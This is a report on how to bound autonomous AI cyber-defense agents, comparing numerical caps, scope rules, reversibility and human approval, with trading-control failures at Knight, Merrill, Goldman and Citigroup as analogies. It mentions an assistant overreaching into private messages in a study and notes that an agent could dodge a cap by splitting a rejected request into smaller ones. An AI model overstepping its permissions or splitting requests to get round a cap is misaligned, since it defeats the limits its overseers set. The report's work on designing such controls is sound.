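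A cap might even reduce the handicap that Chismon describes. A company that knows the worst case may be willing to let the agent act without approval for each action, which would speed up the defense. This works only if the company can judge in advance how much harm the worst case would do.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC was planning to build autonomous defense on a national scale while Chismon was warning that it was not ready. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a system that would pair "red" agents, which look for weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, with "blue" agents, which defend those networks in real time. The NCSC says the system is needed because attackers can already use AI to cut the time for reconnaissance and finding vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes.

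Cyber Shield is still mostly a plan. Some automated scanning of British networks exists, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not, and the NCSC has given no timeline. The NCSC intends to test the technology first with defenders in government and critical sectors.

The Cyber Shield plan calls for both speed and limits. Its agents would work within parameters set by their owners, government bodies or regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026). The system is meant to take rapid defensive measures nationwide, such as blocking malicious domains. The parameters will matter because a false positive at that scale could cut off a legitimate service for a very large number of people.

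Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching mean that defense "won't operate at true machine speed in practice". Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, another security company, said that most breached organizations were failing at basics such as passwords and were not typically victims of sophisticated AI attacks. If they are right, a cap on containment is not the main thing slowing most defenders down.

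### A vendor's case for taking AI "off the leash"

The plainest call for more freedom comes from Curt Aubley's eSecurity Planet article on autonomous defense. Aubley, chief executive of Sevii, which sells such systems, argues that human oversight in security teams now "borders on bureaucratic" and that defenders can only catch up if AI detects and fixes problems without waiting for approval at every step. Aubley accepts that the results won't always be perfect but expects them to be better than the current ones.

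Even Aubley doesn't propose removing every limit, and would keep human approval for high-value systems. Aubley objects to routine approval, which could be dropped while keeping a numerical cap.

Aubley also says that attackers get a head start of 241 days on average. This is weak evidence against caps, because most of that delay probably comes from failing to notice the intruder. An agent that found intruders months earlier would be a great improvement even if it could isolate only 20 machines a minute.

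More recent events better support the concern about speed. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers who use AI agent frameworks are giving up stealth for speed, whereas some of CSET's interviewees suggested in 2023 that automated attackers might go slowly to avoid detection. In December 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA called for faster containment of intrusions that use AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the NCSC's account of recent incidents, in which agents attacked organizations' internet-facing systems in quick succession, taking some services down and compromising other systems. The weaknesses and tools were familiar, but attackers could use them more quickly, persistently and cheaply.

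But fast attacks are older than these agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites WannaCry, ransomware that spread between networks with no human direction and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. A limit too low for a defending agent to stop a fast AI attacker may also be too low for it to stop a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

### How a limit could lose to a worm

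Suppose a worm gets into the company with 10,000 hosts and doubles the number of infected laptops every minute. The agent correctly identifies each one, but the gateway allows only 20 isolations a minute and 200 in total. The outcome depends on how many laptops the worm has infected when the agent starts. The table gives the number still infected and online just before each new batch of isolations:

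| At the start | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 60 | 80 | 360 |

If 30 laptops are infected when the agent starts, it contains the worm easily. With 40, it isolates laptops as fast as the worm infects new ones until it reaches its cap of 200 isolations after nine minutes, after which the worm spreads freely. With 50, it falls further behind every minute. Without limits, it could have isolated all 50 in half a second.

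That is a real drawback, but a slightly higher limit would avoid it here. At 26 isolations a minute, the agent would clear the worm that started with 50 laptops in four minutes, after isolating 124 of them. The higher limit would also let the faulty rule from the earlier example isolate 52 machines before staff noticed, up from 40. But the company has to choose the limit before it knows how fast the worm will spread.

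The case against caps on grounds of speed therefore turns on several questions:

- Do real attacks outrun a reasonable limit before a person can raise it?
- Is the limit what slows the defender down, or are late detection and slow approvals the bigger problem?
- Would the attacks that a cap lets through do more harm than the mistaken isolations it prevents?
- Could an intruder deliberately set off false alarms until the agent had used up its allowance?

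## The case for authorized scope, reversible actions and human approval

Even a weighted cap limits only how much an agent can cut off, not which machines or when. Some researchers and government agencies agree that agents need bounds, but think the amount matters less than what the agent is about to affect, whether anyone can undo the action and whether a person can step in. On this view, isolating one payment server at noon may be riskier than isolating fifty spare laptops at midnight.

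### A scope borrowed from self-driving cars

The maker of a self-driving car declares the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call this the operational design domain. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply the idea to autonomous cyber defense. An organization declares in advance which combinations of asset, time window, data sensitivity and response an agent may handle alone. A simplified version of their example looks like this:

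| Dimension | Inside the scope | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Computers not in live use, test accounts | Live account permissions, customer-facing services |
| Time window | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data sensitivity | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
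| Response | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one host | Revoke credentials across the whole organization |

The scope is the set of combinations of asset, time window, data level and response that the agent is authorized to use. An organization can therefore allow the agent to slow traffic to a customer-facing server but not to isolate it.

An action outside the scope isn't always forbidden. In the example, isolating a protected asset needs approval from two people, and sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit prior authorization. If the agent lacks current information about planned changes, it can only make recommendations. The organization can also define exceptions. For example, it might temporarily allow the agent to isolate a live server when there is both a severe ransomware warning and a recent attestation (evidence that a system is in a trustworthy state).

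### Control states and the chance of an override

How freely the agent may act depends on which of four control states it is in:

- **Advisory:** the agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- **Reversible automated:** the agent acts alone if staff can undo the action within a set time. The example is quarantining a host that they could reconnect within minutes.
- **High-impact automated:** the agent takes serious actions that the organization authorized in advance, and a person must review them afterwards.
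- **Halt:** the agent stops and keeps only minimal permissions.

Alarms, overrides and problems with software updates can change the agent's state. If a rollback rehearsal fails, the agent loses its authority to act alone until staff have tested the rollback again.

Kang and colleagues also want organizations to measure human oversight instead of assuming it works. They define intervention probability as the chance that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time limit, in a given state at a given time. An organization would estimate it from records of how quickly staff respond, whether the override channels work and who is on call. An organization passes their audit only if at least 95% of overrides arrive within the limit.

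Suppose a company sets a five-minute limit for overriding the agent and runs 20 drills by day and 20 at night. Staff override the agent in time in 19 of the daytime drills and 12 of the night drills, so the estimated success rates are 95% and 60%. The company passes for daytime use but not for night, when it could let the agent only recommend actions for staff to approve. But if staff can't override the agent quickly at night, they can't approve its requests quickly either, which would give an intruder more time to work undisturbed.

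The measure also depends heavily on the time limit. An agent can isolate a host in under a second, so an override four minutes later only undoes the isolation. Fast responses in drills don't show that staff would recognize a mistake in a real incident.

### A file migration mistaken for ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and often renames them in bulk. In the main example from Kang and colleagues, an agent detects mass renaming on a critical application server, so it isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account its software runs under. But the renaming was part of an approved bulk migration, and the quarantine disrupts a service customers use.

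Their audit then checks scope, logging, human override and rollback. The action fails on scope because nobody had told the agent about the migration. It passes the other three checks because the logs are complete, a person could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback works, but customers still lose the service. Good logs help staff reconstruct the mistake, and overrides and rollback can shorten the outage, but only the scope check could have prevented it.

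Kang and colleagues recommend limiting the agent to giving advice whenever information about planned changes is missing. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before it acts, and withdraw its authority after repeated false positives on the same type of asset. A numerical cap would not have helped, because isolating one critical server uses only 100 of the 200 points in the earlier example of a company with 10,000 hosts.

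The exception for severe ransomware warnings could allow the same mistake again. A migration that looks like ransomware may well produce a severe warning, and a healthy server would probably have a recent attestation. The framework is also inconsistent about freezing the software account of a critical system, which its definitions list as high-impact but the migration example treats as reversible.

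Kang and colleagues evaluated SecODD only by working through this scenario and one other on paper. They did not measure any deployed system, and they call the audit results illustrative.

A simulation offers some indirect evidence that fixed limits on authority help. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested language models that could close security alerts on a simulated network modeled on Google's published infrastructure. The models removed 90% of the false positives they saw, but also discarded 31–44% of the attacks. In a later design, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was very confident. In three simulated runs, the model discarded none of the 25 attacks left to it, but in three fresh runs it discarded four. The designs also differed in other ways, so the policy may not explain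 all of the improvement, and closing an alert is a different kind of decision from isolating a machine.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

Five national cybersecurity agencies from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance take a similar view. In joint guidance issued in May 2026, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they advise organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to expand their autonomy in stages.

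Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Containment here means limiting the damage an agent can do, rather than isolating machines to stop an attack.

The agencies recommend grading each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend that a person approve high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, beforehand. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

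This guidance covers AI agents in general and doesn't address defense agents separately. Read literally, it rules out letting an agent isolate an important server on its own, because that is not a low-risk task. CISA, one of the agencies behind the guidance, also called for faster containment in December. Organizations can follow both pieces of advice if people or fixed playbooks do the faster containment, or if agents do only the low-risk part of it.

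### Disagreement over what counts as reversible

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility the most important of five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow, because it "converts an error into a cost". The others are:

- how much harm a wrong action would do;
- whether there is time for a person to review it;
- whether an independent tool can check it;
- whether an attacker could influence the information behind it.

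Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope" in advance instead of approving every action. The machine could take reversible actions inside the envelope at full speed, and staff would audit a sample afterwards. Any action outside the envelope would wait for approval, and if it couldn't wait, the machine wouldn't be allowed to take it.

Researchers disagree about how to classify host isolation, one of the most basic containment actions. Kang and colleagues treat it as reversible. Ghanem would let the machine isolate a live host only if the organization has tested automatic restoration. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) describe a prototype that can quarantine a mailbox without human approval, but they class disconnecting a host as irreversible and require a person to approve it.

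General reversibility scales for AI agents are even stricter. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They put changes to access or availability in the fourth class, "hard to recover", for which the agent should ask for approval every time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades changes to permissions as irreversible. Under either scale, an agent would need approval to revoke an account.

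Part of the disagreement over reversibility is about what has to be undone. If an organization rates isolating a system as reversible because the connection can be restored, it leaves out the work or sales lost in the meantime, which may be most of the harm.

### How much protection approval adds

Human approval protects the organization only if the approver sometimes says no. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what participants had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action separately allowed 40% of these overreaching actions.

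Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 67% of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. An "ask" rule therefore gives much weaker protection than a "never" rule.

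These volunteers supervised pretend errands, and trained security analysts may well be more careful. But analysts face far more requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue and finds that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe, although it did not test human reviewers. Agents should probably ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that matter.

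Approval also takes time, which published figures can leave out. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to human approval. But their breakdown of the stages ends when a recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so the figure excludes the time the analyst takes to decide.

### Three cases for numbers and scope

To compare the two approaches, suppose the company with 10,000 hosts keeps its weighted cap of 200 points and also considers a scope rule. Under this rule, the agent may isolate laptops and ordinary servers without human approval, but it must ask before isolating critical servers or any server under maintenance.

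In one case, the agent misreads a log and tries to isolate a critical login server at 9 a.m. This uses 100 points, so the cap alone would allow it, and hardly anyone could log in. The scope rule would instead send the request to a person, who could reject it. The weight of 201 from the earlier example would have the same effect, but it is a scope rule written as a number.

In another, a faulty detection rule leads the agent to isolate 500 laptops one after another. Each isolation affects a permitted asset at a permitted time, and staff can reverse it. The scope rule therefore allows all 500, but the cap stops the agent at 200. If a technician needs three minutes to reconnect each laptop, reversing all 500 isolations would take 25 hours of work.

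Finally, suppose a real intruder breaks into an ordinary server while staff are upgrading it on a Sunday. The agent is right to isolate the server, and the cap allows it because isolation takes only 10 points. The scope rule makes the agent wait for a person, and the intruder keeps working until someone answers. However, the cap allows the correct action only because it ignores the upgrade, so it would also allow a mistaken isolation.

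| Case | Numerical cap | Scope rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly isolating a login server | Allows it | Asks a person | Asks a person |
| Wrongly isolating 500 laptops | Stops at 200 | Allows all 500 | Stops at 200 |
| Correctly isolating a server during an upgrade | Allows it | Asks a person | Asks a person |

A gateway can easily apply both checks and forward an action only if it passes both. Using both catches the mistakes that either check would catch, but it also causes every unnecessary delay that either would cause. It still allows some mistakes, such as wrongly isolating 200 laptops on an ordinary weekday.

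The company could reduce the delay by letting the agent take milder actions while it waits for approval. In their second scenario, Kang and colleagues suggest responses such as rate limiting or blocking only the source of suspicious traffic. During the Sunday upgrade, the agent could block the intruder's address for 15 minutes while a person decides whether to isolate the server.

The company could also set a separate cap for each situation. On a normal day, the caps might let the agent isolate up to 200 laptops, five ordinary servers and no critical ones without human approval. During maintenance, they might let it isolate one ordinary server. A scope rule is then a cap of zero. The maintenance cap would allow the correct isolation on Sunday, but also one mistaken isolation during any other upgrade.

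Supporters of scope rules already accept some limits on quantity. In that second scenario, an agent locks out an organization's legitimate users after a clock error makes their login codes fail. Kang and colleagues list the lack of a blast-radius cap among the faults. Ghanem's envelope for blocking suspicious traffic includes rate limits, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend them too. The disagreement is mostly about which control to rely on most.

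### The cost of rules about context

Writing rules that depend on context takes much more work than setting a numerical limit. The definition of SecODD gives examples of four kinds of asset, four kinds of time window and seven responses. With three levels of data sensitivity, that makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 336 combinations. A few broad rules could cover most of them, but someone has to check that those rules don't permit a dangerous combination.

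Reversibility rules are also harder to test than numerical caps. To test a cap of 200 laptops, an engineer can send 201 requests and check that the gateway rejects the last one. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of their reversibility rules, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules. The checks therefore showed that the software followed the rules, but not that the rules were right. When they compared their grades for 481 software tools with grades based on the tools' built-in labels, 118 differed, or about a quarter.

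They also found that undoing an action can cause new damage. When they restored a file from a saved copy, they erased any work someone else had added since. A defense agent that restored old firewall settings could similarly erase a network engineer's later changes. Classifying such an action as reversible in the agent's rules is therefore correct only until someone makes another change.

Someone also has to keep the rules current. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official advice on software that collects security logs and runs automated playbooks, warns that a poorly maintained system may mistake normal behavior for an attack and isolate it. An organization that runs such a system itself should expect to assign several full-time staff to it. Scope rules would add to their work, because the rules depend on accurate lists of assets and planned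 changes. In the migration example, one such entry was missing. Limiting the agent to advice whenever this information is missing avoids that mistake, but an outage in the change calendar would then stop automatic containment across the company.

Some context rules avoid most of this work. "Never revoke every account in the company" is about as easy to write and test as a cap, and it is unlikely to go out of date. The rules that take the most work depend on details that change every week. A cap of 200 laptops still works reasonably well after the company buys another 500, but a rule that lists a server as a test machine becomes wrong when customers start using that server. The weights in a numerical cap can also go out of date this way.

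## Whether pre-trade limits stopped faulty trading programs

A cap protects a network only if the organization builds it properly, sets it at a sensible level and leaves it switched on. Trading firms have been trying to do this for more than ten years. US brokers have had to comply with most of the Market Access Rule since July 2011. Regulators have published detailed accounts of several occasions when faulty software or a typing mistake got wholly or partly past a firm's controls.

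### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. Knight handled around a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of its orders went through SMARS, a routing program that sent each customer order (the parent) to exchanges as one or more smaller orders (the children).

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg.

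Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter earlier in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff didn't usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

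When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders carrying the reused flag, ran Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't send this information to SMARS. The 212 orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved more than 10%.

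Staff looked for the fault while the router kept running. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. The rollback spread the fault, although returning to a program's previous version is usually a cautious step. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Similarly, staff who don't know why a defense agent is misbehaving would do better to cut it off at the gateway before trying to repair it.

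### What Knight had in place of a limit

The Market Access Rule had been in force for a year by then and required Knight to have a pre-trade limit, but no computer at the firm was comparing its total exposure with a threshold and rejecting orders that would exceed it. Knight's case therefore doesn't show that pre-trade limits are ineffective.

Knight checked orders for errors mostly before they reached SMARS, its order router. The 212 customer orders were valid and passed. The fault arose later, inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the exchanges. One price control kept child orders within 9.5% of the best available price at the time SMARS received the parent order, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

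The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that nothing enforced. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades happened. It sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

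Rough arithmetic suggests that a connected limit would have prevented most of Knight's loss. Knight's final positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in the first second. If trading had stopped there and Knight had lost the same 7% of the position, it would have lost about $140,000. In practice, the loss would have been somewhat higher, because orders already on their way to exchanges could still have traded.

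An even simpler check might have caught the fault. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Millions left for the 212 that entered, a mismatch that takes no expertise to recognize. A defense agent's gateway could similarly compare the number of isolation commands with the number of alerts.

Knight already had automatic stops in one trading group, whose strategies shut down when their losses passed a limit. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Reviewers never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so they missed the gap in more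 than a year of reviews.

### Merrill Lynch's limits

Merrill Lynch had connected its limits to its order flow and still caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill had set the limits so high that they were ineffective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about three months of normal trading.

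*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the legal blog SEC Actions, describes Merrill's limits. The firm checked each order's size, value and price, and whether it duplicated another. In July 2011, most orders from the unit that traded shares for institutions faced a value limit of $250 million and a size limit of between 5 million and 25 million shares. In April 2013, someone at the firm used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. The order was less than a tenth of the lowest size limit. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which suggests the original limit had little to do with the firm's normal business.

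Lowering the limit would not have been enough in every case. In September 2012, a customer asked Merrill to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over the course of a day, and a trader mistakenly sent the whole order for immediate execution. Tyco's price rose 4% in under two seconds. The customer wanted to trade that many shares, so a limit on customers' orders would have had to allow it. A much lower limit on the orders sent to the exchange could have caught the mistake without refusing the customer. Similarly, a defense agent may have good reason to isolate 200 machines over a day but not within a second.

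Merrill also reviewed its controls regularly and found that they were functioning as expected, but this did not show whether the limits were low enough. A tester could send an order for 25,000,001 shares every year, see the gateway reject it each time, and never learn that the limit was hundreds of times too high. A test can just as easily confirm that a cyber defense agent obeys a cap on isolated machines without showing whether the cap is too high.

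Merrill paid a $12.5 million penalty, which was then the largest under the Market Access Rule.

### The blocks that Goldman Sachs staff lifted

Goldman Sachs traded options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. One of its programs held a list of trades the firm was willing to make and tried to match them with customers' orders. These offers were supposed to stay inside the program until it found a match. The SEC (2015) found that on August 20, 2013, a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour.

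Two automatic controls could have stopped most of this. Goldman checked the price of each options order, but it allowed a much wider range of prices before the market opened than during the day. The SEC found that a range similar to the daytime one would have blocked thousands of the $1 orders.

Goldman also had a message-rate limit that automatically shut off outgoing orders when the firm was sending too many. When the limit was triggered, an employee lifted the block. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* reports that staff did this repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward. The employee, who worked in a monitoring unit called Mission Control, believed the job carried the authority to lift blocks and went ahead "because no one objected," according to the Reuters report in The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident*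 (2015). The options traders had not authorized it. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) adds that Goldman had switched to the new system the day before without telling Mission Control.

That last detail makes the employee's decision easier to understand. A message-rate block shows that a firm is sending many orders but not why. Someone who doesn't know that new software is running has less reason to suspect a fault and may treat the block as a nuisance holding up customers. Other staff stopped the program from creating orders and began cancelling the bad ones before the open, but not fast enough. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts had traded, covering 150 million shares.

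Goldman could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million, mostly because the exchanges canceled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under rules for clear errors. Goldman's own limits did little to reduce the loss. No outside body can reverse a defense agent's mistakes as the exchanges did.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. Instead of entering 58 million in the order screen's field for the basket's value, the trader typed it into the field for the number of units of the share index the basket was based on. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

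The screen should have exposed the mistake, but the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that a data feed was down and the system replaced the missing index price with −1. It multiplied this by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

Next, the system displayed a single pop-up with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the other 646 as soft blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and overrode them without reading the list. A last confirmation box gave the value of the remaining orders as roughly $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

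From there the orders went to an algorithm that split them into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. Several more controls then applied, some of them before any shares traded and some while they were trading:

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system canceled 58 of them | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused 7 on arrival | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended 242 after they began to trade | $163 billion |
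| 42 were still free to trade when the trader canceled | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only 0.3% of the basket, but that was still 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The algorithm's slow schedule limited the damage considerably. If the trader had chosen immediate execution, Citigroup would probably have sold far more before anyone could react.

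Surveillance staff contributed almost nothing to stopping the order. The staff who normally watched such orders were on leave, and the desk covering for them didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, the covering staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out what was wrong with the market. A separate team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, but the trader had already noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and canceled the order at 9:10.

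The hard blocks applied to each stock separately. Citigroup allowed up to $2 billion per stock. The $444 billion basket covered 349 stocks, an average of $1.27 billion each, so most of the orders were under the limit even though the basket was more than 7,000 times too large. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the basket's total value. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have canceled the whole basket before any of it reached the trading algorithm.

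### Hard blocks compared with warnings

Citigroup's trader saw hard blocks and soft blocks in the same pop-up for the same order. Only the hard blocks canceled any orders, worth $248 billion. This fits Yan's experiment with an AI assistant, in which "never" rules protected people far better than "ask" rules. But the Citigroup case involves only one trader on one morning, and regulators would not have issued a notice about warnings that led other traders to correct a mistake.

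The soft blocks were also badly designed. One applied to the basket's total value, with a threshold of $100 million, but because of the missing data it displayed "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", and the trader could dismiss it along with hundreds of other warnings. A clear warning that the basket was worth $444 billion, displayed alone, might well have worked.

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA tries to fix both kinds of block. Firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, while ESMA only strongly recommends soft ones. It wants a soft block to trigger at a lower threshold than the hard one and to take some effort to override, such as retyping the order. If an order sets off many soft blocks, the staff who monitor trading should also get an alert. The briefing isn't binding, but national regulators are supposed to use it in inspections.

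ESMA also doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and it requires a proper review that includes the risk and compliance departments before anyone changes the block's settings. Goldman's message-rate blocks fell well short of that standard, because one person in a monitoring unit could lift them several times in a morning.

Traders are also not allowed to get around a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. Citigroup had done something like this four years before the $444 billion basket. The PRA found that in May 2018 a desk tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part without a price limit. Citigroup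 bought 2 million shares in the closing auction and sold none, which pushed up the price. It lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

Splitting the order was not dishonest, and Citigroup later decided that its software should do it automatically. The harm came from resending half of a paired trade without finding out what the order was for. A language-model agent whose request to isolate 50 machines is rejected could just as easily resend it as five requests for ten machines each.

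### What the studies measured

These cases can show how limits fail but not how often, and the main academic study of the Market Access Rule doesn't measure that either. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examined the market after November 2011, when the last part of the rule took effect and ended unchecked access. The checks added a small delay, and some strategies that depended on extreme speed left the market.

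Slowing down the fastest traders made trading cheaper for other investors. Firms that continually offer to buy and sell shares risk trading with someone faster who has already seen the latest news, a problem economists call adverse selection. The slowdown gave these firms more time to update their prices, and the whole benefit went to the investors who traded with them.

This is good evidence against the complaint that pre-trade checks make markets worse, but it leaves open whether the checks stopped erroneous orders, which was the rule's purpose. The benefit also depended on slowing everyone's orders, including those of the fast traders who had been profiting at others' expense. A gateway on a company's network slows only the company's own agent, so a defender should not expect a similar gain.

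ESMA's review comes closer to answering whether pre-trade limits stopped faulty programs. After the flash crash of May 2022, which coincided with Citigroup's sales, ESMA and national regulators sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. In 2024 they examined more closely how firms chose their thresholds and used hard and soft blocks. ESMA had finished that examination by July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025), and found that firms' practice was not always robust.

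The topics of the 2026 briefing suggest what regulators were worried about. ESMA explained that firms must check every order, including the quotes of firms that continually offer to buy and sell, and that they can't rely on the exchange's limits alone. It also warned that a series of small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. The briefing covers how firms manage their controls, but not how many errors those controls stopped.

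### Errors that nobody publishes

Regulators mostly write about limits that failed. When a limit rejects a mistaken order, nobody outside the firm is harmed, and the firm has little reason to publish anything. The enforcement record is therefore a poor guide to how well limits work overall.

The number of incidents regulators investigate does not show what share of errors the limits stopped. Suppose that traders and programs at one group of firms make 1,000 serious errors in a year and limits stop 990 of them, while those at another group make 20 and limits stop 10. Regulators would have ten incidents to investigate from each group, with similar files, even though limits stopped 99% of the errors in the first group and 50% in the second.

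The number of cases is also small. When the SEC announced the Merrill settlement in 2016, it gave five earlier examples of enforcement under the Market Access Rule, including Knight and Goldman. Not all concerned runaway software. The broker Wedbush had let thousands of practically anonymous overseas traders into US markets. There may be few cases because limits were preventing most disasters, because faults on this scale are rare with or without limits, or because regulators pursue only the worst ones.

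The record of penalties also omits most small failures and most correct orders that a limit wrongly rejected. Such a rejection is the trading equivalent of a cap blocking containment during a real attack. Knight, Goldman and Merrill settled without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings. And when regulators write that a particular control would have prevented an incident, they already know exactly what went wrong.

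Citigroup's case is unusually informative because the record includes both the orders that limits stopped and those they let through. But regulators reported the blocked orders only because the others caused trouble. To estimate how often limits work, researchers would need firms' logs of rejected orders and a way to tell which were mistakes. A company that runs a defense agent can make this estimate more easily, because it can log rejected actions itself and have analysts check a sample.

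### Where the limits worked

The four main failures came from what firms connected to their hard limits, where they set those limits and who could lift them. None involved a hard limit that was switched on and applied to an order over the threshold but still let it through.

At Knight, the checks came too early, before the program that turned one order into thousands. The same problem could easily occur on a network. If an agent sends the command "isolate the finance department" to a management tool, which expands it into 300 commands, a gateway in front of the tool counts only one action. The cap therefore has to apply after the last step that can multiply an action.

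The count also has to be complete and current. Goldman calculated how much of its capital was at risk only every 30 minutes, and for several months it left out a number of its business units. The SEC treated this as a separate failing that did not cause the options incident, but the same failing would make a limit on a fast defense agent ineffective. The agent in the earlier example could isolate all 10,000 of a company's machines in 100 seconds, and a count that the gateway updated every half hour might still be zero.

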